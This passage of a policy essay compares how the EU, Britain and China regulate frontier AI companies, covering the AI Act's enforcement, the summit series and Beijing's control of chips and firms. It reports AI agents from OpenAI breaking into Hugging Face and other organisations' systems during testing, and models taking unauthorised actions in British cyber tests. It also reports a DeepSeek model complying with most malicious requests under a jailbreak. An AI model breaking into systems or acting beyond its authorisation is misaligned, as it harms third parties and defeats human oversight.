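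European worries about competitiveness fit the pattern better. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in 2025 that she wanted Europe to be "one of the leading AI continents", and the Commission dropped a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI. The machinery exemption followed lobbying by German Chancellor Friedrich Merz, whose country has a large machinery industry. The Omnibus also extended concessions for small firms to somewhat larger ones. Birhane and colleagues would count much of this as governments adopting the industry's framing, but officials can worry about slow growth without being lobbied.

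Late standards probably made some delay hard to avoid, and fear of economic decline led the EU to loosen the rules more widely. This resembles Lindblom's structural power, in which governments accommodate businesses because they depend on their investment, but investment by Europe's own manufacturers seems to have mattered most. If American frontier developers had captured the process, they would presumably have started by loosening the duties that apply to them.

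### Does the Act change what developers do?

Most frontier developers are based outside the EU, but the Act can still influence their decisions because they want European customers. A company usually trains one model for the whole world, so a risk assessment done for the EU also covers the model it sells elsewhere. A company can instead keep a model out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with Llama models that could handle images. Meta cited unpredictable European regulation, although the main dispute was over data protection, not the AI Act.

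The Act has also affected how companies label AI output. More than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, have signed a separate code on marking AI-generated content, and OpenAI has reportedly extended its marks to audio. This changes OpenAI's products but doesn't affect how powerful a model it trains or when it releases one.

The ban on sexual deepfakes followed an outcry over Grok, xAI's chatbot, which prompted the Commission to investigate the social network X in January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Even this ban regulates the release of a system and leaves its training to the company. A company may not put a system on the EU market if people could foreseeably use it to make such images and it lacks reasonable safeguards. Under the official text, the ban does not stop companies from developing the underlying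 technical ability.

The Act's duty to report serious incidents involving dangerous models had applied for almost a year when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, nevertheless complained that the EU had learned about the break-in from a company blog post. OpenAI then paused some of its training in August, soon after the Commission gained its powers under the Act, but attributed the pause to its own security and safety policies.

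The Commission has since used its powers step by step. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had provided voluntarily to be insufficient (Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

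In November, it asked the companies how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Uuk also describes an open letter from European policy groups and researchers who want the EU to check developers' statements about matters such as compute, because the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

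*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research, which lawyers argue covers both companies' incidents because they happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

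The exemption makes sense for experiments that can't affect anyone outside the laboratory, but these agents broke into other organisations' systems. If the Commission's view prevails, developers will have to satisfy a European regulator about how they contain and test unreleased models, whereas the lawyers' reading would make the Commission wait until a model is on the market. A recall at that stage would not have helped Hugging Face.

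## Britain's delayed AI bill and the international AI summits

Britain has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. The Labour Party promised binding rules for frontier developers before it won the July 2024 election, but by December 2026 its government had not introduced a bill. The business secretary was arguing that a bill could leave the country worse off. Britain has instead relied on its testing institute, partnerships with AI companies and a series of international summits that it started in 2023. The summits helped governments learn about frontier models, but nobody could enforce what the companies promised there.

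### The promise of binding rules

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech that July, which set out its plans for Parliament, the new government said it would seek "appropriate legislation" on these developers but did not list an AI bill. In November, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that within a year a law would make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and give the testing institute more independence from ministers.

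The Guardian reported in February 2025 that the original plan was for a short bill requiring companies to hand over large models for the institute to test. Ministers had meant to publish it before Christmas 2024. By June 2025, Kyle was planning a broader bill for the next session of Parliament. That session began in 2026, and Andy Burnham has since replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, but the bill has not appeared.

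On December 6, 2026, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected calls for a law to slow or regulate frontier AI. He also opposed legally requiring independent testing before release, Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and expecting the risks to go away, according to Corbett (2026) in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*.

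The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had reached the opposite conclusion 18 days earlier. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. No statute lets officials demand access to a model, requires developers to report incidents, controls how they train models or use them internally, or lets a minister halt a release. The committee wants new laws to fill these gaps, including a duty on developers to prevent harm. Seven of its eleven members belong to Labour, so the government can't dismiss the report as an opposition attack.

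### What the government did instead

In January 2025, the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, by the technology investor Matt Clifford, and said it would take forward all 50 of his recommendations. They included a twentyfold increase in public computing power by 2030, wider use of AI in public services, and "AI growth zones" where data centres would get planning permission and electricity faster. The plan also backed the testing institute, but it would not have limited what frontier developers could train or release.

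A month later, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would focus on threats such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The new name fitted the Trump administration's priorities, but the institute kept testing frontier models, including for the risk of people losing control of them.

On the day of the renaming, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using Claude in public services. In July 2025 it announced an agreement with Google Cloud and then signed one with OpenAI, which covered public services, possible investment in data centres and more sharing of technical information with the institute. An agreement with Google DeepMind followed in December. The Anthropic and OpenAI agreements are memoranda of understanding, which neither side can enforce in court.

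The largest investment pledges came in September 2025, when President Trump visited Britain and the two governments signed the Tech Prosperity Deal. American technology companies promised £31 billion, including £22 billion from Microsoft and £5 billion from Google. In December, the United States suspended work on the deal because of wider trade disputes, so Britain had not secured American goodwill by leaving frontier AI unregulated.

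### Reasons for the delay

Ministers have defended the delay in two ways. In 2025, Kyle wanted a single bill that also covered copyright, which the government was fighting over with musicians, writers and the House of Lords. That dispute explains why a broad bill was slow, but a short bill on testing could have left copyright out. In December 2026, Reynolds argued that Britain might pass a law and find it had "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. He added that no country could pass such a law on its own.

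The rest of the evidence comes mostly from anonymous sources. In February 2025, Labour sources told The Guardian that ministers had postponed the bill to stay close to the Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. According to Constantin, the same newspaper reported in December 2026 that officials thought the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) describes the government as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

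The claim that companies bought the delay with investment is only an inference. Ministers had shelved the short bill before the September pledges, though the pledges may have made them less willing to revive it. Proving capture would also require evidence that company lobbying plausibly caused the delay.

Structural power explains more. A minister who says in public that a law might deprive the country of access to a technology is describing almost exactly what Lindblom had in mind. But Britain may be accommodating the US government as well as the companies. AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in October that Britain had spent several weeks working with "the labs and the US government" to keep the institute's pre-release access to models (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

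### Would a law cost Britain access?

Losing access to frontier AI would harm the government's cyber security. Narayan reported that two government pilots using frontier AI had found and dealt with 1,352 vulnerabilities in 18 departments' software. Early access also warns the institute of what attackers may soon be able to do. Constantin reported that the institute found two OpenAI tools could break its hardest hacking test in five hours.

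The best figures on delayed releases come from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. It found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Smith (2026) cites these figures in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* to argue against new British powers. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so such a law can't have caused the delays there. The four-point gap between Britain and the EU is a better guide to what a European-style law might add, though data protection or competition law may account for some of that gap.

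These figures cover releases to customers, but officials worry more about early access for testers. Anthropic's Mythos is the most relevant case because the British institute received it for safety testing and no EU body did. The institute's expertise and close relationship with American testers are at least as likely to explain this as Britain's lack of a binding law, since other countries without a frontier AI law didn't receive Mythos either.

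Having no AI law does not guarantee access to frontier models. In June 2026, the American export order on Anthropic's new models barred all foreign users, including those in Britain, although Britain had imposed no requirements on the company.

Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is right that Parliament has the legal power. Reynolds's claim that no one country could pass binding rules for frontier developers is too strong, since the EU, California and New York have all done so. Reynolds makes a better point about Britain being a medium-sized market with no leading American developer based there, which means a company would lose less by leaving it than by leaving the EU or California. The risk of a company leaving would depend on what the law required. A duty to report incidents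 would give it little reason to leave, but a long wait for permission to release each model might lead it to do so.

### Powers through a cybersecurity bill

The government's position in the autumn was less settled than Reynolds had suggested. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that members of the House of Lords called in September for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. Ministers were exploring powers at the time to restrict access to systems that posed serious national security risks, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). On October 12, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026). He also told companies not to release systems they could not adequately control, although he had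 no legal power to stop them.

A week later, the government proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment is meant to help establish how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from happening again, with the details left to secondary legislation and consultation.

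In Smith's much broader reading of the amendment, an AI developer could count as a critical supplier, wherever it was based, if an energy company used its model. Officials could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and penalise it for refusing. Smith complains that Parliament would have only about a day to examine such wide powers, which is a fair objection even from someone who wants frontier AI regulated.

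If Smith is right, Britain could acquire some of the powers Labour promised without passing an AI bill. But those powers would be poorly suited to frontier AI, because they would depend on who uses a model in Britain rather than how dangerous it is. They could miss a developer that trains a very dangerous model and uses it internally without supplying any British hospital or power company. The amendment is also hard to reconcile with Reynolds's view that compulsory testing before release would be counterproductive, unless ministers intend to use the powers only after release.

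### From Bletchley Park to Delhi

If no country can regulate frontier AI alone, as Reynolds says, the obvious alternative is an international agreement. Britain began seeking one in November 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

| Summit | What governments promised | What companies promised |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and promised to cooperate on understanding the risks | Leading developers would work with governments on testing models before and after release |
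| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU would work on shared thresholds for severe risks | 16 companies would publish safety frameworks, and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries supported open, inclusive and sustainable AI | Nothing comparable on frontier safety, but the Seoul frameworks were due |
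| Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations endorsed voluntary cooperation on access to AI, skills and trustworthy systems | Developers would share aggregated findings on how people use AI and improve testing in more languages |

None of these promises was legally binding. Getting both China and the United States to sign the Bletchley declaration was a diplomatic achievement, but the declaration imposed no duty on any company. The testing plan was separate and did not include China. Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI and Meta had still not given the British institute early access to their next models. By the end of the year, however, British and American testers had examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

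The Seoul commitments were the strongest of the series because they covered development as well as release and had a deadline. Companies had to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the ten days or so before it, as did xAI, though only as a draft. Four more companies had joined the original 16 by then. The research group METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025, so about two in five signatories had missed the deadline, and they faced no penalty. Each company also set its own thresholds, so it could avoid having to stop by setting them high.

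Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published detailed safety information only weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them, and no official body was responsible for deciding who was right.

California and New York later made some of the Seoul promises legally binding through their laws on safety frameworks. The summit was not solely responsible, since Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks before it. But it made them standard practice at many more companies, which probably made it easier for legislators to require them. Britain, which had co-hosted the summit with South Korea, did not pass such a law.

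Governments did worse on their part of the Seoul agreement. They had hoped to develop shared risk thresholds in time for the Paris summit, but that summit concentrated on investment and the public benefits of AI. The United States and Britain declined to endorse its declaration. Vice President JD Vance warned there that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Britain objected instead that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. It denied following Washington, and its complaint was partly that the declaration was too weak.

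The United States endorsed the Delhi declaration, which was explicitly voluntary. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said his government totally rejected global governance of AI. More governments supported the Delhi text than the Bletchley one, but it placed lighter demands on frontier developers, so the growing number of signatures is a poor measure of progress.

### Shared science and testing

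The best defence of the summits is that they gave governments a way to check companies' claims. Britain launched its testing institute around the Bletchley summit, the United States announced its own that week, and other countries followed. In November 2024, ten members, including the EU, formed an international network of these institutes. The members have since run joint tests, for example of whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English will comply with it in another language.

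The Bletchley summit also commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About 100 experts contributed to each of the full editions, published in January 2025 and February 2026. A small country with no testers of its own can use the report to learn where researchers agree and disagree.

This capacity has produced information that companies might not have volunteered, such as the British institute's findings that safeguards were weak and that models took unauthorised actions in its cyber tests. Regulators would need the same skills, so building them first made sense even for a government that planned to legislate later.

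Testing capacity is easier to lose than a law. The American center had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, and the international network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025. Britain's institute is in a much stronger position, but the Commons committee stressed that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about a risk. The institute has also become a reason for having no law, because some officials fear losing that access if they regulate companies. Labour had originally planned to give the institute's work a legal basis.

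### The Paris Call and the UN deadline

On November 9, 2026, President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and AI companies together again, this time outside the regular summit series. About 50 people took part in Paris and online, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. Macron said the participants supported independent public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers.

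Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. They promised mechanisms for shutting systems down, shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the text is weak because it sets no deadlines or common risk limits.

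The missing deadline probably matters, because under the Seoul commitments several companies published their frameworks only days before the Paris summit, and many signatories were late. The phrase "where appropriate" also lets a company decide against outside testing for a particular model by judging it inappropriate. The promise to share alerts could be more useful, given how late outsiders had learned of the warning signs at OpenAI that summer. But the Call gives no outsider the power to penalise a company that withholds them.

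Another weakness of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) is its list of signatories. The declaration says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, yet the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. Google and Meta had both signed the more demanding Seoul commitments.

Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20, the group of large economies that it will chair in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The Commons committee is collecting evidence on whether Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety during that year. The G20 includes the United States and China, which makes it a better route than a declaration by six countries, but its communiqués are not binding either. A convention would bind only the countries that ratified it.

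On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. The UN already has a scientific panel on AI, which can assess risks but can't regulate companies. The United States voted against the panel's appointment in February 2026, though it has since opened talks on AI with China. Guterres can't compel any government to negotiate, and his term ends on December 31, 2026, so his successor will have to press countries to meet the deadline. Countries would also have to agree within the year on how much risk is too much and who may stop a company that exceeds that limit, which they have not done since the Seoul summit.

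## China's control over its AI companies

China's government can give its AI companies orders that a Western government would struggle to give. It can keep a chatbot off the market, tell a company whose chips to buy and stop its founders from leaving the country. Beijing has used this power mostly to control chatbots' answers, the supply of chips and the ownership of companies. It has largely left companies to decide how capable a model to train and whether to test it for catastrophic risks. This suggests that a lack of power over AI companies is not the only reason governments defer to them.

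### Registration before release

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. They apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, this covers any general chatbot. Registration works roughly as follows:

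1. The company tests its training data and its model against a technical standard. Under the 2024 version, staff check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. They also put at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
2. The company sends its results and documents to the CAC's provincial office.
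3. Officials question the model themselves and can tell the company to fix it and try again.
4. The national office registers the service, and the company can launch it.

The standard lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, stolen trade secrets and invasion of privacy, but a model escaping human control is not among them. A model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, but it may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of acceptable ones. The second limit stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse to discuss anything political.

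In July 2024, the Financial Times reported that officials were testing models from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot, and that approval could take months. The Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025, so registration delays companies more than it keeps them out of the market.

Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The label must be visible or audible if the content could mislead people. Companies must also put a hidden label in the file's data.

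These rules apply late in a model's development. The 2023 measures exempt companies that develop models without offering them to the Chinese public, so a company can train a model and use it internally without registering it. The measures also contain no specific rule about publishing a model's weights.

### State money and the AI Plus programme

The government also promotes AI. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, published its plan for the AI Plus programme, which aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumer services, welfare and public administration. The plan targets more than 70% adoption of AI agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. These targets put pressure on local officials to find uses for AI, but they don't specify which models developers should build.

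State investors set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) in January 2025, and some cities give start-ups vouchers to pay for computing. But Alibaba alone said it would spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud computing over three years, more than six times the size of the fund. Beijing therefore influences the largest companies' budgets more by controlling what they can buy than by funding them.

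### Permission to buy foreign chips

Chinese developers wanted more Nvidia chips than their government would let them have. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China had told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing and ordering a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Two months later, Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres had to use Chinese chips. When the United States allowed exports of the more powerful H200, Beijing delayed most imports.

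China began to relax its restrictions on buying Nvidia's H200 chips in July 2026. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number if they explained how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The companies could use the chips only to train models and would have to run the finished models on Chinese chips, according to 권's *중, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진* (2026).

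Beijing was considering approving fewer than 200,000 chips in total, less than half of what the companies had requested (Zafar, 2026, *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*). That was also less than a quarter of the roughly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips that American officials had approved for export.

ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips in August under import licences that Beijing granted case by case, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Most of the chips each company could buy under its American licence had to stay outside the mainland. They had to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the power to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

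Beijing overrode its AI companies in a dispute over the most important input to their business. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. It was willing to slow its AI developers to guarantee Chinese chipmakers a market, but not to let the developers fall far behind.

A limit on chips works a little like a limit on the size of training runs, but it is a poor safety measure because, like an American export licence, it doesn't control what a company trains. Beijing also wants the limit to become unnecessary as Chinese chips improve.

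### Deals and travel

The Chinese government treats leading AI companies and their staff as national assets. In early 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told prominent AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Soon afterwards, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely because the company's parent was holding their passports.

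China's government has asserted control even over an AI company that had moved abroad. The Chinese founders of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, had moved the company to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. China's commerce ministry opened a review in January 2026, and the Financial Times later reported that officials had barred two founders from leaving the country. In April, the state planning agency prohibited the deal and told the parties to undo it.

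### What DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot still decide

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, paid for its early research with profits from his hedge fund, and DeepSeek chose to concentrate on making training cheaper. Its technical report on V3, the model it released in December 2024, gives enough detail to estimate the training compute. For each token, or fragment of text, the model used 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token:

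6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek's total training compute was about a third of the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The total did not affect DeepSeek's legal duties in China, because the 2023 measures contain no compute threshold.

The companies have also made different choices about releasing weights. DeepSeek published the weights of V3 and its reasoning model R1, and Moonshot published those of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 in July 2025. Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models, including very large ones, but kept those of its flagship Qwen3-Max private. These differences would be hard to explain if Beijing had been dictating release policy.

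Open release also suits the government, which encourages it in the AI Plus plan and presents it abroad as an alternative to closed American models. So the companies' freedom to release models openly is only weak evidence that the government defers to them. A better test would be a case in which officials wanted a company to keep a model's weights private and the company published them anyway.

Companies have the most freedom over tests for dangerous abilities. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry association. Their promises included testing their models by trying to make them misbehave, but nobody can fine them for failing to do so.

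In 2025, the American testing center found that a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models in the same test. The center is part of a rival government and has a reason to make Chinese models look bad, but anyone can download R1 and repeat the test. The result suggests that a chatbot that satisfied the censors could still be very easy to misuse.

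### Stopping a training run

State pressure has reportedly slowed at least one frontier training run in China, but the delay was an accidental result of officials' push for a Chinese supply chain, not a safety measure. After DeepSeek's R1 model succeeded, officials encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the training runs kept failing even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training, used Huawei's only to run the model, and missed its planned release date.

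If Chinese officials ordered a company to stop a training run because the model was too dangerous, the public might never find out. The company would have no duty to announce the order, and censors could keep it out of the press. Officials would not need a special law, because a Chinese company is unlikely to ignore a phone call from a senior regulator. But they would have to know about the danger in time, and the 2023 measures don't require a company to report a training run or its model's dangerous abilities before launch.

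President Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks and called for systems of early warning and emergency response. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese standards committee updated in September 2025, discusses loss of control over AI and the risk that AI could help people develop biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The framework is guidance, and China's binding rules are much narrower.

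| Subject | Official safety statements | Binding duty on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content | Frequent | Test the model before a public launch, remove illegal content and report it |
| Fake images and text | Frequent | Label AI-generated content |
| Cyberattacks | The framework lists them as a risk | Report serious network incidents, usually within four hours |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | The framework lists it as a risk | No test for dangerous abilities in the 2023 measures |
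| Loss of human control | Xi and the framework both warn of it | No test or limit on training in the 2023 measures |

The duty to report network incidents, which took effect in November 2025, is stricter than anything OpenAI faced under American federal law when its agents broke into other companies' systems. But it was written for ordinary hacking and failures, so a company might argue that it doesn't cover an experiment that harmed someone else's network.

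Changes to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added the law's first mention of AI. They commit the state to improving risk monitoring and safety supervision, and to supporting research, training data and computing. The changes give officials a basis for stricter rules, but by themselves they don't require developers to do anything.

### How the 2023 rules became softer

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published a draft of the generative AI measures in April 2023. Companies and legal scholars objected that no developer could comply with parts of it, and the final version in July was much less strict.

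| Subject | April draft | July final version |
|---|---|---|
| Who must register | Anyone offering generative AI to the public | Services that could influence opinion or mobilise people |
| Research without a public service | No explicit exemption | Exempt |
| Training data | Guarantee that it is true and accurate | Take effective measures to improve it |
| Answers | Must be true and accurate | Take effective measures to make them more accurate |
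| After a forbidden answer | Retrain the model within three months so that it can't recur | Act promptly, including by retraining, and report it |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan | No separate fine, but existing laws apply |

Some of these changes only made the rules possible to follow, since nobody knows how to train a chatbot that is always accurate. The research exemption matters more for frontier AI, because it made clear that a company could develop a model without the CAC's approval.

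The companies probably had help inside the government. The CAC wrote the draft alone, but six other bodies joined it in issuing the final version, including the planning agency and the ministries for science and industry, whose job is to promote technology. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who has traced how China makes its AI rules, says that scholars, companies and competing ministries all influence the text. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture would be hard to meet, because officials who wanted growth had their own reasons to soften the draft.

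A general AI law has stalled too. The State Council planned to send a draft to the legislature in 2023 and again in 2024, and groups of scholars published their own versions. The 2025 plan dropped the law and included only work on legislation for AI's healthy development. Beijing kept to narrower rules, which it can revise faster. This could be sensible caution about a changing technology, but it leaves no agency with general statutory responsibility for dangerous models.

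### Angela Zhang on tightening and loosening

Chinese technology companies have good reason to believe that the government can punish them severely, even when it is being lenient. In November 2020, regulators halted what would have been the world's largest share offering, by the financial company Ant Group, days before it was due and soon after the company's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them. In 2021, they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan and removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores. The government also banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, which destroyed most of that industry. Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value.

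Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explains these swings in *High Wire* (2024). Top leaders set priorities but depend on agencies for information, and the agencies tend not to report bad news. While the leaders favour growth, regulators leave companies alone and problems accumulate. Once the leaders signal alarm, agencies compete to show loyalty, and neither courts nor companies can restrain them. The agencies go too far, investors pull out, and the leaders learn of the damage late and order the agencies to ease off.

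The retreat was visible in February 2025, when Xi met private entrepreneurs in Beijing, including Ma and DeepSeek's Liang. Economic growth had slowed, youth unemployment had been high, and the United States was restricting China's access to chips. Lindblom's argument about structural power seems to apply here, even though the Communist Party can command companies in ways that elected governments can't. The party's power to make Alibaba change its business didn't extend to making investors confident.

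In an article on Chinese AI regulation, Zhang argues that the AI rules look strict but give the public little protection, and that they have mainly served to signal support for the industry and coordinate the people who develop it. She thinks this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage, but that regulation may then come too late to prevent an accident.

Her account suggests that China could halt its developers very quickly after a disaster but would be slow to act before one. It is less useful for predicting when policy will change, because almost any policy can be assigned to a loose or a tight phase in hindsight. The two phases can also overlap. Since 2025, Beijing has been lenient with companies over model development but has become much stricter about chips and foreign takeovers.

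### The talks with the United States

China's dealings with Washington in 2026 offered another way to slow AI development, because each government could have restrained its own companies if the other did the same. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to set up government talks on AI. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned September talks as the first on AI under the Trump administration.

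On September 12, twelve days before the leaders met in Washington, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei published an essay arguing for a global slowdown. He thought a slowdown would require China's cooperation, but he also wanted the United States to keep restricting advanced chip sales to China. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

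Trump also dismissed the idea of a slowdown. He said that "whoever wins AI, wins" and called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). So each government publicly treated a slowdown as a trick that would benefit the other.

At the White House on September 24, Xi pressed for safeguards while Trump resisted limits, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Xi proposed continuing the dialogue and working together to prevent malicious use, but did not propose that either country train fewer or smaller models.

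The two governments then published nearly identical sentences on AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an agreement to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced the same two measures but called the technology "super intelligence". The White House said both leaders had agreed on that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text uses "AI".

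Neither sentence defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one or specifies who must report it. An early call through a channel could still stop Beijing from mistaking an accident for an attack if, for example, an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company. But each government can pass on only what its own companies have told it, and they may tell it late, as happened in OpenAI's case.

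Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation. He also acknowledged that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The article found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's account.

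The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

| Understanding | Who announced it | What appears in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments, September | One sentence in each government's list, and a month for the next exchange |
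| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments, September | One sentence in each list, with no procedure |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent, November | Nothing in Xinhua's account of the meeting |

Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, by late November, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. It is broader than the one Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons, but both governments put the earlier one in writing. Neither understanding limits what a company may train.

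Xi sounded more concerned about safety than Trump at both meetings, but his words are weak evidence that China would slow down. A country that is behind gives up little by calling for human control, or for shared rules that would restrain the leading country more than itself. Beijing could show it was serious by requiring its own developers to report large training runs or test for dangerous abilities, which would not need American consent. Trump's stated preference for winning is easier to believe because his administration had already acted on it.

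In comments to Castillo and Chan, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute identified the main obstacle to a deal: if the United States wants China's help with frontier safety while restricting its access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" A slowdown today would preserve an American lead, so China would presumably want chips or something else of value in return. But the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips abroad three days before the Shenzhen meeting.
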